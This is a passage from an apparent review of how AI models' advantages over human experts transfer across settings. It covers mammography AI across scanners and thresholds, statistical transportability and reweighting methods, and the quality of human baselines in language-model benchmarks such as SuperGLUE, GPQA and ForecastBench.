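*Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023), an Australian study, found no such lead for a different AI system, even though it included only first screens. The programme it studied uses two readers and arbitration. The system's specificity was 90.1% and the radiologists' was 91.1%, according to *Artificial intelligence in mammography* (Castelo Branco, Franco and colleagues, 2024), a review of external validations. The system's sensitivity was no higher either. Double reading is a stronger baseline than one British reader, but Google's system also recalled fewer first-time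 attenders than the British consensus did. A lead at first screens therefore seems to depend on the software or the service, not just on the lack of earlier images.

### The same software on different machines

Mammography machines have different detectors, and their manufacturers process the images differently. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, audited machines across the UK because software trained on one kind of processed image may work less well on another. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* cites evidence that processing also changes how often radiologists detect tiny calcifications.

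Equipment settings can affect a model and human experts differently. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compared radiologists with the DREAM challenge ensemble on 28,278 mammograms from one health system. The ensemble's specificity fell by 4.5 points for each standard deviation of extra X-ray exposure, while the radiologists' did not change significantly. With firmer compression of the breast, the radiologists' specificity fell by 1.3 points, while the ensemble's did not change significantly. The ensemble's advantage was therefore smaller with more exposure and larger with more compression. These associations were adjusted for several clinical factors, but they do not prove that changing a setting would have the same effect.

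A Swiss study shows how far the advantage can vary within one screening programme. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, a commercial system from iCAD, on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. They first used one threshold for all three types, the one that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, and then chose a separate threshold for each type in the same way. The percentages below are the shares of women whom the readers recalled or the AI flagged.

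| Machine | Cancers | Double reading found | AI found, shared threshold | AI found, machine's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 62 (recalled 3.0%) | 67 (flagged 23.5%) | 65 (flagged 12.9%) |
| Philips | 35 | 33 (recalled 3.7%) | 23 (flagged 5.0%) | 27 (flagged 8.4%) |
| GE | 21 | 20 (recalled 2.8%) | 19 (flagged 22.7%) | 19 (flagged 17.2%) |

At the shared threshold, the AI's sensitivity was seven points above double reading on the Siemens machines and 29 points below it on the Philips machines. But on the Siemens machines, the AI also flagged almost eight times as many women as the readers recalled.

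The AI gave lower scores to Philips images in general. Among women with screen-detected cancer, the median score was 28 out of 100 on Philips machines, 75 on Siemens machines and 74 on GE machines. According to an iCAD executive, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the difference. Lowering the threshold for Philips images reduced the AI's deficit from ten cancers to six.

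The Philips figures are based on only 35 cancers, and Blum and colleagues describe the drop as notable but not statistically significant. The human readers' cancer detection rate also varied between machines, for reasons the team could not identify.

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, found that three AI systems all performed better on Swedish images from Philips machines than on those from GE machines, so Philips images are not difficult for every system. Because a machine that lowers one model's score may raise another's, a result for one product is of little use in predicting how another will perform.

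Schurz and colleagues also measured what happens when a service sets its threshold on the wrong images. They set each system's threshold to match the cancer detection rate of double reading, then compared the results with those from a threshold set on mismatched data.

| Threshold set on | Then used on | Change in cancers detected | Change in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE images | Philips images | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
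| Philips images | GE images | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| Women aged 40–49 | All ages | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |

The ranges cover the three systems. In every row, detected cancers and false alarms rise or fall together, because a wrong threshold moves a model along its ROC curve. A study that reported only sensitivity would make the model appear to improve relative to the experts in the first and third rows, although it had become no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

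### Thresholds from 2016 in the clinics of 2023

Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system in working clinics, which exposed it to several kinds of shift at once. Between November 2023 and February 2024, it read the mammograms of 9,266 women at 12 London screening sites run by two services, without influencing anyone's care. The team had set its thresholds on images from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, they reviewed the recall rates and then made the thresholds stricter.

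| | System's recall rate | First reader's recall rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 points |
| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 points |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 points |
| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.3 points |

Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, so the gap in recall rates is almost the same as the gap in specificity. On the archived images from all five services, the system's specificity was about one percentage point lower than the first readers'. In the clinics, its specificity was initially about seven points lower than theirs, well outside the five-point margin it had easily met on the archived images.

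The team wanted the system to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first readers did. Service 1 met that target, but service 2 did not. The new threshold explains only part of the improvement at service 1. The gap there narrowed by 5.5 points, 4.6 because the system recalled fewer women and 0.9 because the readers recalled more.

The scanners probably explain much of the initial jump. In the archive, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of those scanned on the older Lorad Selenia. Most of the archive came from the older scanner, which was used for 77,840 women, compared with 4,692 for the newer one. The 10.9% rate is close to the first recall rates in the clinics.

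But Kelly and colleagues found that the readers had changed too, becoming more specific since 2016, especially at service 2. This raised the human baseline as the system's specificity fell. The mix of patients also varied, with a higher cancer rate in the weeks after the adjustment than before it.

The system still ranked images as well as before. Its area under the curve for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the archive and the clinics when the team used a comparable short follow-up. That suggests the shift had mainly raised the scores, which a new threshold can correct. Kelly and colleagues expect that larger changes in imaging may require retraining the model, and the Philips results in Switzerland are a possible example.

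The trial included only 73 cancers, all found at screening, so it could not show whether the system still had its lead in sensitivity. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a study needs roughly 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers to measure a difference to within five percentage points. A screening service can see a jump in recalls within weeks, but may need years to learn which cancers a model missed.

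If the service ties the threshold to the readers' recall rate, it will also adjust the model when the readers become more or less cautious, and both scores will move.

### From Britain to the United States

In the clinics, the model's score and the readers' scores changed together. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, the 2020 paper on Google's earlier system, reports a test that changed the model but kept the same American women and the readers' original decisions. The researchers trained a version of the model on British data alone and ran it on the women's mammograms.

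| Version tested on American women | Area under the curve | Lead in specificity | Lead in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.811 | 5.7 points | 9.4 points |
| Trained only on British data | 0.757 | 3.5 points | 8.1 points |

The British-trained version kept about three fifths of the lead in specificity and most of the lead in sensitivity. This is good evidence that what the system learned in Britain was useful in another country, though less useful than training that included American images.

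The remaining lead is partly due to the baseline, however, because these American readers raised unusually many false alarms. If their specificity had been five points higher, the main version would still have been slightly ahead, but the British-trained version would have been behind. If a model loses two points in a new country, whether it still beats the experts there depends on how good they are.

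### How often do researchers test the experts on the new data?

*External validation* means testing a model on data from places or times that played no part in building it. Researchers had documented the best-known failures by 2021. A pneumonia model lost accuracy on chest X-rays from a new hospital, and a sepsis alert from the medical-records company Epic did much worse at an outside hospital than the company had reported. To know whether a less accurate model has also lost its advantage over experts, researchers need to test the experts on the same new cases.

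In mammography, researchers usually have that measurement, because screening archives record what the readers decided. Castelo Branco and colleagues list the standalone results of AI systems from 22 external studies, and give at least one score for radiologists in 21 of those studies.

Thirteen of those studies have a single sensitivity and specificity for the AI and for the human baseline. The AI matched or beat the humans on both measures in four studies, did worse on both in five, and did better on one but worse on the other in four. The tally mixes different products and human baselines, so it doesn't estimate how often AI does better. But it shows that a model can work on outside data and still do worse than the people there.

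One Chinese study in the review compared a model with radiologists on external validation data. The model's area under the curve was 0.778, compared with 0.564 for a junior radiologist with five years' experience and 0.904 for a senior breast specialist with more than 20 years' experience. On the same data, the model therefore scored about 0.21 higher than the junior radiologist and about 0.13 lower than the senior specialist.

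Outside mammography, such comparisons are much rarer. A broad review from 2021, *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, found that many studies had no external validation, that few compared models with expert clinicians, and that only some of those tested both on the same data.

A more recent review, *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy* (2025), covers 15 studies of models that diagnose a common skin cancer. Four of the studies also measured dermatologists' performance, and one of those four was the only study to test its model on external data. So at most one of the 15 could show whether a model's advantage over dermatologists carried over to new patients.

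*Artificial Intelligence in Laryngeal Cancer Detection*, another 2025 review, found that many studies reported models outperforming clinicians, particularly less experienced ones. Most of the included studies had no external data, so there is little evidence in this field on whether the models work elsewhere.

Other reviews compare models' scores on internal and external data. In *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, from 2022, average sensitivity was 89% and specificity 83% in internal tests, compared with 83% and 85% in external ones. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 review of models for the eye disease macular degeneration, found little difference. Sensitivity was 91% and specificity 94% in the nine studies with external validation, compared with 90% and 91% in the five without.

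Neither comparison follows the same set of models from one population to another, so differences between the models could hide a real drop or produce a false one. Even a real six-point drop in sensitivity would leave the advantage unchanged if clinicians' sensitivity also fell by six points on the outside cases. A model could also stay as accurate as before but lose its advantage in a hospital with better clinicians.

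The studies that did measure both models and clinicians have mixed results. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis*, a 2026 review, pooled four studies of models that detect a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Thirteen clinicians had an average sensitivity of 79% and specificity of 92%. In external validation, the models from the same studies had 93% and 89%, but the confidence intervals overlap on both measures. Separate averages for models and clinicians are also weaker evidence than a comparison on the same patients.

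*AI-Model for Identifying Pathologic Myopia Based on Deep Learning Algorithms* (2021) tested experts and models on the same external data. The models did slightly worse on this data than on the full dataset, but the best one still identified pathologic myopia, a severe form of short-sightedness, with 96.9% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for a general ophthalmologist.

The 2026 study *A transformer-based deep learning algorithm for diagnosing spinal infections* likewise tested both the model and radiologists on patients from a second centre. That test included only 30 patients, so it could reliably detect only a large difference between the model and the radiologists.

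## When can an advantage measured in one place be expected in another?

Researchers can calculate a model's advantage over experts in a new place from the mix of cases there if the original study included every kind of case found there, and if both the model and the experts would do as well on each kind as they did in the study. The second assumption is usually safer for the model than for the experts, who read cases differently from one service to the next.

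*Transportability* means the conditions under which researchers can use a result from one population to compute the result for another. Some statisticians reserve the word for populations that don't overlap. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) gives the example of a model built from the records of Manchester hospital patients. Applying it to all UK hospital patients is a question of *generalisability*, because they include the Manchester patients, while applying it to people who visit a family doctor is a question of transportability. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, describe the calculations as much the same in both cases.

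### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers list the threats to applying a result elsewhere but seldom state the assumptions that would justify it. In their main example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and someone wants to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

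P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P\*(*z*), summed over the age groups *z*.

Here P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) is the probability of outcome *y* in Los Angeles when researchers give treatment *x* to people of age *z*, and P\*(*z*) is the share of New Yorkers of that age. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in people under 50 and by two points in older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, the average effect there is 7.6 points. If 40% of New Yorkers are under 50, the formula gives an average effect of 5.2 points in New York.

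A *selection diagram* shows where the two populations might differ. It is a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, plus extra points called *selection nodes*. An arrow from a selection node to a variable means that the variable might arise differently in the two populations. If a variable has no such arrow, the researcher is assuming that it arises in the same way in both.

In the two-city example, a selection node points to age. The formula is valid because no selection node points to the outcome. If one also pointed directly to the outcome, New Yorkers might respond differently from people of the same age in the other city, and knowing their ages would not be enough.

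Reweighting by the wrong variable can make a correct result wrong. Suppose neither study records age, but both record language skills, which improve with age, and New Yorkers have better skills. If New Yorkers have better skills because they are older, the Los Angeles result may need adjusting. If they are the same age but learned the language younger, the result already holds in New York, and reweighting it by language skills would introduce an error. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so researchers need outside knowledge to decide which one applies.

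Pearl and Bareinboim mainly discuss the effects of treatments, but their approach also suits an AI system's advantage. The treatment is whether the model or an expert reads the image, and the outcome is whether the decision was right. In a screening archive, both read every image, so the model cannot have done better just because it had easier patients.

### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes are known

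Long before a service learns which cancers a new model missed, it knows how old the women are, which machines it uses and who is attending for the first time. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, worked out when such features are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. They need outcomes from a *source* population and only the features from the *target* population, along with two assumptions:

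- People with the same measured features have the same chance of the outcome in both populations.
- Every combination of features in the target can also occur in the source. Statisticians call this *overlap*, or positivity. The reverse isn't necessary, so the source may include people unlike anyone in the target.

Each person in the source then gets a weight that depends on their features *x*:

weight = Pr(target | *x*) / Pr(source | *x*).

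These are the chances that someone with those features, drawn from the two samples combined, came from the target or from the source. Suppose a British archive and a new service each supply 1,000 women, with 140 first-time attenders in the archive and 300 in the new service. Each first-time attender in the archive gets a weight of 300/140, or about 2.1, and each of the other women gets 700/860, or about 0.8. The weighted archive has the same share of first-time attenders as the new service, and the model's average error in the weighted archive is the estimate of its error in the new service. With many features, the groups become too small for this counting to work, so researchers fit a statistical model that predicts which sample a person came from.

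Leaving out the weights can make a model look much more accurate than it is in the target. Steingrimsson and colleagues simulated a population in which outcomes were harder to predict for people with high values of one feature, and made such people more common in the target than in the source data. They call a feature that is associated with larger or smaller errors a *prediction error modifier*. Both assumptions held and the prediction model had the right form. Its mean squared error in the target was 45.8. The weighted estimate from the source data was also 45.8, but the unweighted estimate was 22.5.

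In *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) extended the method to the area under the curve. Because that measure compares one sick person with one healthy person at a time, each pair gets the product of their two weights. They used it to estimate how well a lung-cancer risk model built on a screening trial would rank people in a nationally representative American sample. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) developed a version for average error that combines the weights with a prediction of the outcome and needs only one of the two to be right. Because the mix of patients affects the area under the curve, Liu, Mao and Wang (2025) warn against comparing it across studies with different mixes in *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Generalization and Cross-Study Benchmarking*.

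Weights can also describe a population that doesn't exist. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) estimated how well models would do if patients' histories gave no clue to the diagnosis. They estimated each patient's risk from earlier hospital notes, then weighted each patient with the disease by the overall rate of disease divided by that risk. If 10% of patients have the disease, a sick patient whose notes suggested a 40% risk gets a weight of 0.25, and one whose notes suggested 2% gets a weight of 5. The models did worse in the reweighted population. This may be partly because the models infer the history from the image, which would add little for a radiologist who already knows it. High-risk cases may also be harder to tell apart.

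For diagnostic tests, researchers more often assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across populations than that people with the same features have the same risk. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) compares the two assumptions in an invented example, where a test moves from a population in which 10.9% of people get a disease to one in which 17.6% do.

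| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original population | 69.0% | 80.4% | 30.0% |
| New population, true values | 68.2% | 78.2% | 40.0% |
| New population, if predictive values carry over | 74.1% | 76.1% | 30.0% |
| New population, if sensitivity and specificity carry over | 69.0% | 80.4% | 42.9% |

Neither assumption is exactly right, although the second comes closer here. Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue that none of these measures is a property of the test alone, because each depends on how common the various causes of the disease are. In mammography, sensitivity should stay the same if cancer is more common in the new place only because women there have more tumours of the usual kinds, but it will probably change if their tumours are also larger, as in clinics for women with symptoms.

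### Reweighting the advantage

Because the model and the readers judge the same women, researchers can reweight the difference between them directly:

target advantage = Σ (group's share in the target × advantage within the group), summed over the groups.

Each group should be weighted by its share of all women screened for recall rates, of the women with cancer for sensitivity, and of the healthy women for specificity. If first-time attenders are 15% of the women screened but only 10% of the women with cancer, their sensitivity has a weight of 10% in the overall figure.

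The formula works if the model's errors and the readers' errors both stay the same within each group.

Webster-Clark and colleagues point out that when researchers apply a difference measured in one place to another, they need to adjust only for features that change the difference. A service where more women have dense breasts would need no adjustment if dense tissue lowered the model's and the readers' specificity equally. In the Freiburg study of women with symptoms, though, only the software raised false alarms in dense breasts, so anyone applying that result elsewhere would have to adjust for density.

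The results on first screens from Kelly and colleagues are simple enough to work through by hand. Google's system recalled fewer women than the first readers at first screens and more at later ones. If *p* is the share of first screens, the overall difference in recall rates, in percentage points, is

−4.7 × *p* + 1.9 × (1 − *p*).

At the British share of 14%, this reproduces the published difference of 1.0 point. The difference falls to zero at a share of about 29%, although rounding in the published rates alone could put that share between about 28% and 30%.

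The same method works for cancers found. At first screens, the system found 0.8 more cancers per 1,000 women than the first readers, a difference that could be due to chance. By subtraction, it found about 1.95 more per 1,000 at later screens. A service with 29% first screens should find about 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women with no extra recalls, if it counts cancers over the same 39 months.

In the first round of a new screening programme, every screen is a first screen, so the formula predicts 4.7 points fewer recalls. That prediction is less reliable than the one for 29%, because British first-timers are mostly in their early fifties, while a new programme would also invite women in their sixties who had never attended. "First screen" is also partly a proxy for "no earlier images", much as language skills were a proxy for age. Some women new to a programme may bring mammograms from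 a private clinic, and the readers might then treat them more like returning attenders.

### Why readers need a selection node of their own

A selection diagram of a screening comparison would probably represent the model and the readers differently. Pearl and Bareinboim do not discuss human readers, so this is an inference from how models and readers work. A fixed version of a model with a fixed threshold gives the same decision for the same image in London, Copenhagen or Tokyo. The place can affect the model's decision only through the images produced there, so the decision needs no selection node of its own unless someone changes the software or the threshold.

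Readers respond to more than the image. They may flag more cases when they expect more disease, and their decisions can also depend on workload and local rules, such as the recall limit in the experiment by Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues. So a selection node often has to point directly at the readers' decisions, and reweighting by the women's features cannot correct for the difference it marks. In the London clinics, reweighting by scanner type could have predicted much of the jump in the system's recall rate, but not the change in the readers since 2016.

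A modest change in the readers is enough to cancel an advantage carried over from another place. If 40% of a service's screens are first screens and its first readers recall 11.8% of first-time attenders, as first readers did in Britain, the formula predicts that Google's system would have a recall rate 0.7 percentage points lower than theirs. If the readers recall fewer than about 10% of first-time attenders and nothing else changes, the system would recall more women than they do.

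The right correction depends on where the selection node points:

| Difference between the places | Effect on the model | Effect on the readers | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different ages or share of first screens | Same decision on a given image | Same, if they read each group as before | Reweight |
| Different machine | Gets different images | Get different images | Reweight, if the source has enough images from that machine |
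| New software version or threshold | Decisions change | None | Rerun the model on stored images |
| Different recall targets, workload or training | None | Decisions change | Measure the local readers |
| Two readers instead of one | None | A different human baseline | Use results for that baseline |

### A second reader is not a different set of patients

Webster-Clark and colleagues' conditions for transporting a treatment effect include that the treatment be the same in both places. When a country with double reading borrows a result from a country with single reading, the human "treatment" differs. Weighting the records cannot correct for this, because it changes how much each woman counts without changing the decision recorded for her, and a lone reader's records contain no second opinion or arbitration.

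Each number below is calculated from the British figures as the system's recall rate minus the human baseline's, in percentage points, assuming the rates within each group stay the same.

| Share of first screens | Compared with first reader | Compared with consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.9 | +3.1 |
| 14% (the British sample) | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| 29% | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| 50% | −1.4 | +0.9 |
| 69% | −2.6 | 0.0 |
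| 100% | −4.7 | −1.4 |

The system recalled 2.5 percentage points more of the women in the study than the consensus did. Its difference from first readers ranges only from −4.7 to +1.9 points, depending on the mix of first and later screens, so no change in that mix can reproduce the 2.5-point difference. Dividing the women into finer groups might reproduce it, but the result would still be a comparison with a single reader on a different mix of women. The system would recall as many women as first readers if 29% of screens were first screens, and as many as the consensus if 69% were.

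To get from one baseline to another, researchers need the gap between the two on the same women:

advantage over the consensus = advantage over the first reader − (consensus score − first reader's score).

In Britain, the consensus recall rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than the first readers' at first screens and about 1.2 points lower at later ones. A service that already uses double reading can measure this gap from its own records without running the model. A service that has always used single reading has to use a gap measured elsewhere and assume that its own readers and arbitrators would behave like the ones there.

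Clinical trials of AI assistance have a similar limit. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which applies Pearl and Bareinboim's framework to regulation, argues that a successful trial supports only the combination of model, clinicians and workflow it tested.

### Unmeasured differences and missing groups

Checking the assumption of equal risk at equal features requires outcomes from the target, which are missing. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, call the assumption uncertain and sometimes controversial. They propose recalculating a model's accuracy under violations of different sizes. For a yes-or-no outcome, they multiply the odds of the outcome by the same factor at every combination of features and see how much the accuracy changes.

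The researchers tried this on a model that predicts death within ten years of coronary artery surgery. The source group was patients who had declined to join a randomised trial but had surgery anyway, and the target group was patients whom the trial had assigned to surgery. In both groups, the average age was about 51 and about one in ten patients were women. In the source group, 18.6% of patients died within ten years. They let the death rate in the target group range from half to twice that, which meant multiplying the odds of death by about 0.4 to 3.5.

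Across the plausible death rates, the model's estimated Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.25. So a model can look useful under one plausible death rate and worse than a constant 50% prediction under another, even though every recorded feature stays the same.

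A model's advantage also depends on the human score, so there are more ways it can fail to carry over to another place. The unmeasured difference might be in the women, for instance if more of them have a family history of cancer, or in the readers. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) draws a similar distinction for treatments, where weights can partly correct for a changed mix of patients but not for changes in standard care that alter how patients with the same features fare.

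*Weight a Minute* (2025) found that weighting a study's result to an inappropriate target population can introduce more bias than leaving it unweighted. If the women a service sees are quite different from the national population, reweighting to national statistics could give it a less accurate estimate than using the published result unchanged.

The features also have to mean the same thing in both datasets. Webster-Clark and colleagues transported the results of a trial of two breast-cancer chemotherapies to patients in a national registry. Whether a tumour is positive for the protein HER2 affects treatment, but this information was missing for 53% of trial patients and only 10% of registry patients, so the researchers had to combine "negative" and "unknown" into one category in both datasets.

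Reweighting a study's results to match another population cannot account for groups the study left out. The British sample covered women aged 50 to 70, so it provides no data on how the readers or the system would perform on the younger women in a programme that starts at 40. For most women, Kelly and colleagues also needed a later clear screen or a cancer diagnosis to establish whether they had cancer. They warn that excluding women without follow-up may have removed some underserved women who could not attend regularly. The data might therefore include too few such women to reweight the results for a service that has many of them.

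A group that is present but rare in the study causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose it makes up 1% of a study of 1,000 women but half of the target. Its ten women each get a weight of 50, and everyone else gets about 0.5. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², gives about 40, so the weighted result is roughly as uncertain as one from 40 women.

In the British archive, for example, only about 80 of the women scanned on the newer Hologic scanner had cancer, if the disease was as common among them as in the whole sample. For a service that uses only this scanner, the estimate of the system's sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* recommends that when retraining isn't possible, users apply a model of treatment effects only to the kinds of patients for whom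 there is strong trial evidence. The same restriction would make sense for a claim that a model beats experts.

### Measuring locally instead

The alternative is to measure the model and the readers in the new place. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a comparison accurate to within five percentage points takes about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. A service that screens 25,000 women a year would reach that number in five to seven months, but the results for cancers diagnosed later would take another three years.

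A service with a digital archive can avoid most of the wait by running the model on its old images, because it already has the readers' decisions and many of the later diagnoses. This measures the model's advantage over the service's own readers without assuming anything about readers elsewhere. But the archive comes from older machines and perhaps different readers, so the service still has to check whether the result holds today. The British thresholds went wrong between 2016 and 2023 because of this kind of change.

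For most services, a mixture of the two methods looks best. Measuring recall rates doesn't require patient outcomes, so a service can run the model silently for a few weeks and compare its recall rate directly with the local readers'. It then needs transported results only for cancer detection. British services can also partly check the assumption about their readers by looking up their own interval-cancer rates in a national information system. If a service's rate is far from the study's, its readers or patients probably differ from those in the study, and the transported advantage deserves less trust.

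A new programme has no archive, and a small one may need years to collect enough cancers, so both depend on results from elsewhere. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that studies state which people, tasks and settings their findings are meant to cover, and what further evidence would be needed to extend them. It would help even more if studies published the model's and the experts' scores separately for each group of cases. A programme could then weight those scores by its own share of cases in each group and see whether the model still has an advantage.

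## Which people have language models been compared with?

Researchers have compared language models with crowdworkers earning a few dollars an hour, scientists answering questions in their own field, and pooled teams of forecasters and mathematicians. On several tests, a model beat one group of people but lost to a stronger group on the same questions.

The range is wide partly because researchers have to recruit people to take most tests of language models. Screening archives, by contrast, already hold the decisions of working radiologists. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), researchers too often use whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers.

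### Crowdworkers on SuperGLUE

By 2023, the best models outscored people on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a widely used test of language understanding. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found that for seven of the tasks, those people were crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. The table covers five of the ten tasks and gives the highest score among the five leading models.

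| Task | People | Human score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Majority vote of five crowdworkers on 100 questions, $23.75 an hour | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| ReCoRD | 2,257 crowdworkers, $3.60 an hour | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE | Majority vote of five trained annotators on 500 questions, $17 an hour | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| MultiRC | Majority vote of four native speakers on 166 questions, pay unknown | 81.8 | 89.6 |
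| WiC | Average of individual annotators on 300 questions | 80.0 | 77.7 |

Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may help explain the large gap on ReCoRD. The human scores also mix two kinds of baseline. Some are a group's vote, but the score for WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is an average of individuals' scores. WiC is the only task in the table that people won, and a vote would probably have widened their lead.

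On BoolQ, the crowdworkers answered only about 3% of the questions that the models did. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the best model's lead of 3.4 points could be due to chance.

In the first version of SQuAD, a reading test, workers marked the phrase in a passage that answered a question, and the researchers scored one worker's answer against the other workers' answers. The human baseline could therefore lose points when two workers marked slightly different phrases, even if both answers were reasonable. The best systems scored 8.3 points above that baseline.

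### What reviews of human baselines have found

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. They checked each baseline against a list of good practices drawn from research on measurement. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of "super-human" performance. Romero and colleagues, whose co-authors include Wei, name some recurring faults: samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different questions for people and models, and no measure of uncertainty.

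The verdict is about the evidence and does not imply that the models are worse than people. A careless baseline can also overstate how well people perform, for example if researchers test only their most able colleagues.

Missing details make it hard to tell whether a human baseline is too high or too low. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 tests that combine images with text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a score. One report stated a time limit for the people tested, and one stated their screen resolution.

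Research that uses people as judges has similar gaps. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined language-research papers in which people rated text written by models. In 15% of them, the researchers did not report how many texts people rated, and in 23% they did not report how many people took part. None of the researchers calculated in advance how large a sample they needed.

### Four tests with a weaker and a stronger baseline

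Some tests are more informative because researchers measured two groups of people, or scored the same people in two ways.

| Test | Weaker baseline | Stronger baseline | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA science questions | Skilled outsiders: 34% | Specialists: 65% | 39% in 2023 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Average virologist: 22% | Top 6% of virologists: about 44% or more | 44% in 2025 |
| ForecastBench (average error, so lower is better) | Median forecast of the public: 0.121 | Pooled superforecasters: 0.096 | 0.122 in 2024 |
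| FrontierMath contest | Average team: 19% | All eight teams pooled: 35% | 22% in 2025 |

**GPQA** consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It compared models with specialists in each question's subject and with outsiders who were highly qualified in other subjects. The outsiders could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. When the test launched in 2023, the best model scored about 5 points higher than the outsiders and 26 points lower than the specialists.

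Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the specialists' score rises to 74% when mistakes they acknowledged are excluded. Models passed the specialists within about a year. On GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of the questions, specialists average about 70%, and Romero and colleagues put leading models at 85–88%.

A panel of specialists would be harder to beat than one specialist. If five specialists were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, their vote would be right at least 84% of the time, and most of the models' lead over one specialist would disappear. Real specialists probably share some errors, which would make the panel's gain smaller.

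A medical test had a much weaker baseline. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 80–85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues. A generalist would normally look things up or refer such a patient to a specialist. The system's lead of at least 60 points was therefore measured against physicians working in a way that few hospitals would choose for these cases.

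**The Virology Capabilities Test** avoids that mismatch by asking each virologist about practical laboratory problems in their own speciality. The virologists could use the internet, but OpenAI's o3 model still scored about twice their average in 2025 and beat 94% of them. Models had therefore passed the typical specialist well before late 2026.

In most fields, a weak baseline makes a model look more useful than it is. In virology, it can also make a model look more dangerous, because developers use virology tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, developers should report how many people took part in the human baseline, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Developers who have no human baseline should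 explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

**ForecastBench** scores the probabilities that people and models give to future events. It again uses the Brier score, with an outcome of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the summer of 2024, members of the public and expert forecasters each answered 20 questions from a set of 200, and the researchers combined the answers within each group.

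Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost exactly matched the public's median forecast, but it was clearly behind the pooled forecast of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Pooling cancels many individual errors. If one person gives an event a 90% chance and another 50%, and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.13, while the squared error of their combined forecast of 70% is only 0.09. For this reason, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) think AI had probably already passed the average individual by a wide margin (*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*).

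The phrase "superforecaster-level" can therefore be misleading. Lee and colleagues note that recent studies use it for the combined forecast of a group of experts, which is harder to match than one superforecaster's. These scores are for models from 2024, when that group was the only one of the three baselines still ahead of the models. They are a poor guide to models' forecasting in late 2026, since Lee and colleagues report that newer models were already consistently better by 2025.

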